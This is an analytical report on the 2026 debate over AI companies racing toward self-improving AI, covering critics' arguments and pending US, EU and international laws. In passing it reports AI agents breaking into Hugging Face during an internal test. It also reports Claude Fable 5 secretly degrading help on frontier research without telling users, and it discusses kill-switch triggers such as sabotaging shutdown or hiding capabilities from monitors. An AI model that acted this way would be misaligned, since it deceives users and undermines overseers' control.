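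That calculation assumes the careful company doesn't change how anyone else behaves. If its presence makes everyone hurry enough to raise both risks by a third, the overall risk with the company in the race is 20%, the same as without it. Staying would then achieve nothing, and any more hurrying would make staying harmful.

The benefit of staying also shrinks if the careful company isn't much more careful than the others. If a careless leader meant a 12% risk instead of 20%, staying would save only one percentage point, and a 10% increase in risk from racing would more than cancel it. Gonzales reports that the Future of Life Institute's safety index for summer 2026 gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI a C, but both a D+ for existential safety. The institute is a party to this dispute, and its index covers evidence only up to June 3. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, saw a much bigger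 difference between them but still did not think that Anthropic's greater care was enough.

### How each company's presence feeds the race

Critics have some evidence that the companies push one another. Marks said developers continue mainly because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon told Axios that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead.

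Anthropic's history fits this argument. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that presented itself as more safety-minded, and it became OpenAI's chief rival, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. The forum essay *Anthropic and Dario's dream* accepts that Anthropic is mostly sincere but accuses it of creating "a dangerous counter-narrative to AI safety efforts". If a respected company presents gradual development with plenty of testing as the responsible course, people become harder to persuade that nobody should build superintelligence. The essay objects to that course because testing can reveal a problem without showing anyone how to solve it.

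Anthropic's presence in the race has also helped the critics. Hubinger's and Marks's warnings carry weight because they work there, and the company has published evidence about automated research that outsiders would otherwise lack. Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic, so the size of Anthropic's effect on the pace of the race is unknown. But a company that claims an exception because it makes the race safer should have to show that it doesn't also speed it up enough to cancel the benefit, and none of the companies has shown this.

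Short of quitting, a company could also prevent its own staff from using its best model for frontier AI research. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in June that a company with the best model should do this if it wants a slowdown. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that the frontier then wouldn't advance, "by definition". That holds only while no rival is close behind. Still, the company would give up less than by closing, because it could keep its customers and much of its influence. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself. He was testing Anthropic's consistency, and he thinks RSI should be as open to everyone as possible.

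The reply that others would continue is strongest against a demand few of these critics make, that one company quit entirely while the rest carry on. It is not a reason to oppose rules that would bind every company. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI might have good objections to a particular bill. But if it believes that slowing down is worthwhile only when every company must follow the same rules, it should say which version of those audits it would accept.

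## Critics who doubt the warnings

Other critics notice the same gap between the companies' warnings and their plans, and trust the warnings less because of it. Some think talk of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is mostly marketing, or a way to get rules that would hurt competitors. Others accept that AI will transform society but expect people and institutions to determine how quickly. Still others worry more about the companies' power than about runaway machines. These views are independent, and each needs different evidence.

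### RSI as a sales pitch

Anthropic published its essay *When AI builds itself* on June 4, 2026, three days after announcing that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, a step toward selling shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown. In his view, the growing share of code written by AI showed only that the technology was helpful. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about criticism that it had overstated what its systems can do.

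The timing is weak evidence that the warnings are marketing. Clark had published his 60% forecast in May, and Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei warning in June 2025 that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast". A company that warns this often will have a recent warning whenever it files. Better evidence would be inflated numbers, or a company telling investors something different from what it tells the public.

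The essay's most striking claim is that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Further down, Anthropic calls a similar eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. A skeptic can fairly complain that the caveat comes long after the number, but including it at all is some evidence that the essay is not just an advertisement.

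Anthropic's pitch to investors is more revealing. In November, Willison (2026) transcribed Anthropic's video promoting its share sale. It describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally good model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to take 100 units of computing power takes 25. Multipliers stack, so a second fourfold multiplier would cut that to about six. Anthropic told investors that these discoveries could come faster as it approached recursive self-improvement, because Claude would make them "entirely by itself". It also said that rivals would find the advantage hard to copy.

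So Anthropic does use the prospect of recursive self-improvement to sell shares. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from the public prospectus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. But Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot", whereas a company using fear to attract investors should have played it up.

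News coverage gave a different impression. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and harm too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the risk section had nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing. Both impressions can be right because most of those pages deal with other threats to the business. Companies also have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the length of the list is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes.

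### Rules that could shut out rivals

In November 2025, after Anthropic publicized a cyberattack carried out with AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to a US senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its largest company, bends regulation to its own advantage. LeCun thought Anthropic wanted to scare legislators into restricting open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* likewise argues that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

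David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, makes the same charge. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks thinks Amodei uses fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. The DMV is the office where Americans queue for driving licenses, and Sacks expects AI models to face similar waits for approval while China continues developing its own.

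Rules can favor large companies even if nobody intends it. Suppose safety testing costs every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year in August, so it would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue. A company with revenue of $500 million would pay 10%.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He cited SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also wants tougher tests for the most capable models than for those behind them. His preferred version of the pacing that employees called for in their July letter would slow only the very best models, which would let challengers catch up. The rules he describes would reduce Anthropic's own lead.

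Exemptions address the cost of compliance better than they address the worry about open models. As Axios' *AI's manifesto war* points out, a company can't monitor or recall a model after people have downloaded it. A law requiring either would in effect ban even small developers from releasing open models. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open models and test those that come close to the frontier.

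Anthropic's interests are clearest in foreign policy. In July, Amodei called for tighter controls on the chips and "distillation" (training one model on the outputs of another, often a competitor's) that help China build powerful open models. These controls would directly hold back some of Anthropic's rivals. An article from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, adds that a pause could head off stricter laws, give overstretched companies time to focus on profits, and provide "a convenient public reason for a plateau" if progress was slowing anyway.

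These arguments show that leading companies could gain from safety rules, but not that they designed the rules for that purpose. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* calls the accusation "a charge, not a proven motive". To support it, critics could show that the companies back rules with high fixed costs and oppose exemptions for small developers, or that challengers give up after such rules take effect. OpenAI's alleged lobbying against mandatory audits doesn't fit the charge very well, because a company trying to burden its rivals with paperwork should welcome audits.

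### What the companies have given up, and what a motive proves

Anthropic's most expensive stand was its refusal to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The company told investors that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. This is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose business over a principle, but not that it would give up its lead in automated research.

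OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. Companies have also delayed or shelved finished models. Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. The investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei for turning the public against AI, which has fed opposition to new data centers. Amodei thinks the public turned against AI because of a lack of trust, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

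Despite these costs, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to a reported $65 billion in August. The company has therefore been able to afford caution so far, and a reputation for it may attract customers and staff. The costs make it hard to believe that the warnings are entirely for show, but they aren't evidence of what the companies would do if safety meant losing to competitors.

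The newsletter writer saanyaojha considers Amodei earnest but notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that "sincerity and self-interest can share a bunk bed". Even a completely insincere warning can still be true, so doubts about Amodei's motives are a reason to get a second opinion, but not a reason to think the warnings are false.

Learning that a company profits from warning about RSI removes a reason to believe in the danger, but it isn't evidence against the danger. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that RSI is seriously dangerous. A disinterested expert would warn you 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it weren't, so that expert's warning should raise your estimate to 50%. A company that profits from warnings might issue one 90% of the time either way, in which case its warning should leave your estimate at 10%.

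The skeptics have financial interests too. Jensen Huang champions open models and runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on. Mark Zuckerberg accuses rival laboratories of spreading "doom" and runs Meta, which competes with them. Anyone who rejects the AI companies' warnings solely because of their financial stake would have to reject these skeptics' claims for the same reason.

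In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates about self-improving AI to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it "a scandal" that this dream still shapes them. That origin may explain why the idea appeals to people in Silicon Valley. But I. J. Good made the central argument decades earlier, and it depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier.

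### Capable AI and slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree more substantially with the companies. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's capabilities will.

Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. Many AI chief executives take the potential seriously but expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing the technology. Defenders of existing institutions see the obstacles clearly but treat them as permanent, and may resist self-driving cars even where they are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and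 colleagues want more people to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and have founded a nonprofit, STABL, to work on this.

Medicine is their main example. They accept that clinical trials would still take years even if AI found drugs faster, but then ask how to speed up testing, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

The view grew out of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They contrast their view with one that treats AI as something like a separate species.

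Kapoor and colleagues want to measure progress toward RSI rather than dismiss it, but they think most current tests measure the wrong thing. The tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI has improved rapidly at such tasks, but the researchers see a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended work. In their own first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. If the chasm persists through several more generations of models, that will support their view of RSI. Their view of institutions would be supported by different evidence, for example if hospitals, courts and offices change slowly even after AI can do much of their work.

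Anthropic agrees with much of this. It wrote in June that for most people, bottlenecks would still set "the felt pace of this future", even if AI research ran at the speed of computers. The remaining disagreement is about what happens inside the companies. A hospital may take five years to adopt a new system, but an AI company can put its agents to work on the next model the same day. OpenAI's agents were also able to break into Hugging Face without Hugging Face adopting them first. Slow adoption by institutions may therefore protect people from sudden unemployment, but much less from loss of control of AI.

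Kapoor and colleagues recommend resilience, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks. They treat alignment as only one defense among many. A well-secured computer network, for example, limits the damage an AI agent can do whether it is misaligned or following a criminal's orders. Their position is less reassuring than it first sounds, because it requires a great deal of work from institutions that they describe as slow.

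### Howard's test for a company that wants a slowdown

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai fears concentrated power more than fast progress. In response to something Anthropic had just done, he proposed that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI research, but that everyone else should be allowed to use it for that purpose.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In a 319-page document about the model, it disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, without telling the user. The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and said the hidden limits would avoid "accelerating the actors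 most willing to violate these terms".

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the reaction was fierce. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said that concentrating such capabilities would slow science. Anthropic apologized the next day and made the limits visible. It explained that hidden safeguards could be narrower and quicker to build because users can't probe them. But it kept the restriction, and Willison reports that Fable now openly passes such requests to a weaker model.

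Howard objected that Anthropic still allowed itself the use it denied to others, so the frontier would advance and Anthropic's lead would grow. Under his rule, if company A were six months ahead of company B, A's researchers would go back to weaker tools while B got access to A's best model. B might catch up in three months. Once B pulled ahead, the restriction would pass to B, and A would get access to B's model.

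The rule therefore always handicaps the leader and helps everyone behind it. The frontier would still advance, because A could make progress with human researchers and older models, and B could use A's model to overtake A. The rule would close gaps between companies more reliably than it would slow the field, and it would hardly slow the field at all if the leader were only a few weeks ahead.

Universities, startups and developers of open models would all benefit, but rivals with enough chips to turn new ideas into frontier models would probably benefit most. Amodei similarly says that open models shift power toward whoever has the most computing power. Careless developers would also benefit, and Anthropic gave that danger as its reason for the limits.

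The rule also assumes that people can agree on which model is best and can tell frontier research apart from a company's other work, which would be hard at a company where AI writes most of the code. It also assumes that the leader releases its best model. A company could dodge the rule by keeping a stronger model secret, or it might have to release one it considered too dangerous, as Anthropic once considered models of Fable's class.

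Howard can accept these problems because he doesn't want the slowdown. He is addressing a company that has the best model and says everyone should slow down, and he can ask it to follow its own advice without agreeing with that advice.

Anthropic doesn't strictly fail this test. It has said only that it expects to slow down if other developers verifiably do, whereas Howard's rule would have it restrict itself while giving its competitors its best tool. But as he described, its restriction limited others and exempted Anthropic. A company seeking dominance would do this, and so would one convinced that it was the most careful.

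Other evidence for Howard's fear is mixed. Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". This account is second-hand, and Anthropic called it "complete and utter nonsense". But Anthropic also told investors that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that harm society. Howard would have a stronger case if the models that companies keep for themselves became far more capable than those they sell, or if Anthropic gained a clear lead and then broke the promise in its safety policy to delay.

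## How lawmakers and governments have responded

Officials disagree about how to respond to companies that call their own research dangerous but continue it. The Trump administration has publicly argued that the United States shouldn't stop because China wouldn't. Legislators in several states and some members of Congress want to be able to see what happens inside the companies and halt it. By December 2026, large developers had to tell some governments how they manage catastrophic risks, but the main American and European laws didn't limit how far or how fast a company could automate its research.

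### The administration's case for racing

On September 8, two days after OpenAI announced its research intern, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown. Axios quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters."

Bessent supports some oversight. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, he was one of three senior officials who revived an executive order on frontier models after President Trump had pulled it at the last minute. Trump signed it around the start of June, although David Sacks had led attempts to stop it. The order created a voluntary system in which the government tests frontier models and gets early access to those with advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI said it would comply. The system includes a 30-day review period, but the administration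 classified the details. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, called this "egregious" and expected the order to lead to licensing.

A company can automate its research with models it never releases, so testing before release may come too late. Dave Kasten, a policy specialist who commented on the order, thought the bigger question was how much the government would learn about models that companies use internally. He pointed out that Anthropic staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

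The administration has also restricted models without settled rules for doing so. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that fears of cyberattacks led the administration to intervene twice in the summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It has been willing to delay finished models, but not the research that leads to new ones. It publicly resists anything like "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, though officials privately admit that they can't leave the industry entirely alone.

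The chief executives' own proposals have a similar gap. Like Hassabis's proposed standards body, Amodei's and Altman's plans focus on outside scrutiny before a model reaches the public. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Altman has suggested a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries.

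### The state sponsors' appeal and the lobbying charge

Five sponsors of state AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois think legislation is too slow to be enough. On September 3, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, third parties would be able to verify it, and it would last until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems.

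The sponsors wrote what they consider the country's three strongest AI safety laws, yet they called coordinated pacing efforts "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They still want state, federal and international action, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. Unlike the laws, a pacing effort would have no way to penalize a company that refused to join.

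Such an agreement might also conflict with antitrust law. In June, Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered an amendment that would exempt organizations that coordinate to reduce AI security risks, including through delay (the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, doubts that the companies mean what they say about regulation. Days after the joint statement, he wrote on X that there was "a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's opposition to mandatory outside audits in several states as an example.

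OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," Ball, by then its head of strategic futures, told Axios. Such a policy would be useful, but it doesn't answer the charge, because a company that reports its own incidents still decides which ones to include. An auditor could look for any it left out.

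OpenAI could better defend itself by saying that it prefers one federal system to a different audit in every state. In June it proposed mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models, though without letting the evaluators "approve or block deployments". This preference would explain its opposition to state audits if it also supported equally demanding audits in Congress. Its president, Greg Brockman, has donated to Leading the Future, a political group that favors faster AI development. OpenAI says it doesn't direct the group, and Altman has defended the donations as a way to "fight back" against competitors. Bores isn't neutral either, since he was running for Congress when the group was spending on elections. Still, OpenAI's answer gives little reason to doubt that it has called for rules while resisting the ones on offer.

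### What existing law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from "internal use of its frontier models" and from models that get around oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

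The law therefore covers models that a company doesn't release. But a developer doesn't have to disclose how much of its research is done by AI or whether progress is accelerating. It also sets its own risk thresholds, and it has to publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to a third party.

The rules on incidents are narrow. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped from a laboratory without hurting or deceiving anyone might fall into neither category. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its reported August rate.

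New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois' SB 315 adds an outside audit of whether a company is following its own safety framework, according to Transformer. A company could pass this audit by following a weak framework.

The European Union's AI Act has stronger substantive requirements but is less clear about internal use. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate the models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. It has appointed a 60-member scientific panel, including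 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to support enforcement.

An accompanying code of practice explains how companies can comply. It names loss of control as a risk they must assess and lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can contribute to such risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

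However, the Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" on models before a company puts them on the market or into service. An explanatory passage adds that the duties shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If OpenAI built an automated researcher and never sold it, the company could argue that the system was exempt. A regulator could reply that the system is essential to ChatGPT if it designs the next version. The Act doesn't settle that question.

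### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they released a broad discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and in July they introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into tiers. Anyone who trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Loss of control would count even if it injured no one, which would close the gap in California's rule.

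"Large" developers would be those with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. They would have to publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and usually report every three months on "catastrophic risks arising from internal use". For "very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, a federally licensed organization would also assess whether the safeguards were adequate. Its reports, due at least every six months, would have to cover internal use.

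The revenue test could miss startups founded to automate AI research. A company that spent $5 billion training models, used them only for its own research and sold nothing would never count as "large". It would have to report incidents, but not the risks of using its models internally.

The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if a model helped with certain weapons, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. This definition fits an agent that escapes and attacks a power grid better than it fits flaws that slowly compound from one model to the next. Faster research would not trigger any duty by itself. Anthropic could repeat its November declaration about its research threshold without triggering any of the bill's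 emergency powers.

The assessors would judge a model safe if its expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". A company could use this test to justify enormous risks if it expected large enough benefits. For example, if it valued a model's benefits at $10 trillion and put the chance of a $100 trillion disaster at 5%, the expected loss would be $5 trillion and the model would pass. The result also wouldn't depend on whether the people at risk would share in the benefits.

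Its strongest provision is the emergency power in Section 8. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes. Section 8 would let the government halt automated research inside a company, which none of the laws described above clearly does.

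Very large developers might not have to hire an outside assessor under the bill until the middle of 2028, after OpenAI's target date for its automated researcher. If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, the government would have about six months to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable license to hire an assessor.

The July summary omits some of the June draft's provisions, including protection for employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI law. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's outline of the draft, that protection included reinstatement and double back pay. It might not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, because their dispute was over how they handled sensitive information, not reports of lawbreaking.

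The bill's main political obstacle is its effect on state law. As introduced, it would forbid states to impose new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The June draft would have overridden state rules for three years. Supporters thought this was a reasonable trade-off for building federal expertise quickly. Opponents feared that states would be unable to strengthen their rules while Congress, which had passed no frontier safety law, did nothing.

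On November 19, Trahan proposed overriding only state laws with weaker protections, "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). No new bill text had appeared by the end of the month. The original bill had six sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, had pushed for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

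### The kill-switch bill and a proposed ban

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a simpler bill in the U.S. House on July 23. H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system, and a company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would be considered denied.

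The triggers include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from monitors, and pursuing a goal that nobody intended. They match the feared behavior much more closely than the FRONTIER Act's casualty figures do, and they don't require anyone to be hurt first.

But the bill applies only to companies that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exempt a model used only for research, and perhaps any model in its first year on sale, although the department could update the definitions. The incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

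Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the text is dated July 13, more than a week before the disclosure. Broadband Breakfast calls the attack "the breach behind the bill". The bill might not have applied to the breach, which began during an internal test with an unreleased model.

The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's power the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lieu's bill would give a similar power to another department. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is "dangerously unclear" who would use such powers, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Shutting down a research agent may affect only its developer, but shutting down a widely used model could interrupt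 hospitals and payment systems. Lieu's bill would have the department consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but it leaves much of the detail to later rules.

Lieu's bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before new members take office in January, when he will become the fourth-ranking House Democrat. Bills that don't pass by then lapse and must be reintroduced. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

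Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). His proposed ban is stricter than the conditional one that the Future of Life Institute wants.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances. One would unite progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to limit the pace of AI, and the other would unite members of both parties who want to strengthen America's lead and speed up adoption. Democrats will control the House in January, but that won't settle which approach wins.

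### Think-tank proposals

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants Congress to set up a temporary committee with members from both chambers. The think tank's article *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* describes the potential threat from automated AI research as serious and urgent enough for "Congress to act decisively". Responsibility is scattered across committees. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its commerce and science committees and Lieu's bill to homeland security. But a joint committee can fail to agree, as the one Congress created in 2011 to reduce the deficit did. The AI committee was still only a proposal in December.

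The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, responded to the AI employees' July letter with 23 recommendations. It found evidence for rapid progress toward fully automated research, but thought the resulting speedup and the dangers were less well understood. It therefore looked for measures worth taking even if the fears proved wrong.

Several recommendations would give the government better information. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would get at least $84 million a year and write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. Other recommendations would strengthen defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, tighten controls on chip exports and make it easier to build data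 centers in America.

IFP proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and at what level, rather than slowing down now. If a company reached that level, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to applying the AI it already had. For example, a company using 100,000 chips for automated research might switch half of them to serving hospitals or testing alignment methods. Frontier research would slow, but the company would lose less than in a full pause because the chips would stay in use.

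IFP's recommendations are more practical than a general call for pacing, but they leave the hardest decisions open, including where to set the thresholds. Some of them could speed up AI development, since more electricity and data centers would support more research. IFP accepts this because a larger American lead would give the government more time and bargaining power. That works only if the government uses the lead to proceed carefully, not just to extend it.

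| Measure | Models used only inside a company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Risk summaries to the state, usually quarterly | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely follows California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Exempt in many cases; the boundary is disputable | Duties on frontier models in force |
| Trump's executive order | Unclear; the details are classified | In operation, voluntary |
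| FRONTIER Act | Regular reports, outside assessment and emergency orders | In House committee; revised text awaited |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered | In House committee |
| Joint select committee | Would depend on its mandate | Proposal |
| IFP's recommendations | Transparency about automated research | Proposals |

### Britain, China and international bodies

In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At a follow-up meeting in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The promise ought to restrain OpenAI if it has no safe way to reach full recursive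 self-improvement, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, and no government can enforce the promise.

Britain's main contribution since then has been its AI Security Institute, which works with developers to test their frontier models. Official testing also carries risks, and IFP notes that the institute has reported a security incident similar to OpenAI's, though less serious.

The Chinese government has also acknowledged the danger. Its 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework did not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, replicate and try to seize control from people. In 2025 the government proposed a global AI cooperation organization and launched a drive to spread AI through the Chinese economy. The United Nations agreed that year to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, both advisory.

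The United States and China already have a dialogue on AI. IFP wants the United States to use it to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on both tasks. These steps are modest, but they would give negotiators a draft to sign if governments later decided they needed a slowdown.

### Does the China argument hold up?

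Bessent's argument assumes that China is close enough to overtake the United States, that it wouldn't stop even if America did, and that no agreement could change this. It also assumes that whoever gets ahead will be able to control the technology.

The first assumption is partly right. In June, Transformer reported that the research group Neo Research had estimated DeepSeek's newest model to be roughly three to six months behind the leading Western models. If China is six months behind and keeps its pace, a three-month American pause would halve the lead, while a one-year pause would put China six months ahead. So the evidence supports Bessent's argument against a long pause by America alone, but not against a short one.

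Even that calculation may overstate the harm of a pause. Some Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models, so it might slow if those models stopped improving. The comparison also leaves out the stronger models that American companies keep for internal use, which outsiders can't test. But Chinese companies may have hidden models too, and automated research could help them close a gap faster than before.

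There is less evidence about China's intentions. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, accuses China of trying to make American businesses dependent on its technology. That may justify concern about Chinese influence, but it doesn't show that China is racing to build AI that designs its own successors. A government that mainly wanted customers could accept limits on full recursive self-improvement. China has also warned about loss of control, which gives it a reason to negotiate. But these warnings don't prove that China would stop development, just as similar warnings from OpenAI don't prove that OpenAI would.

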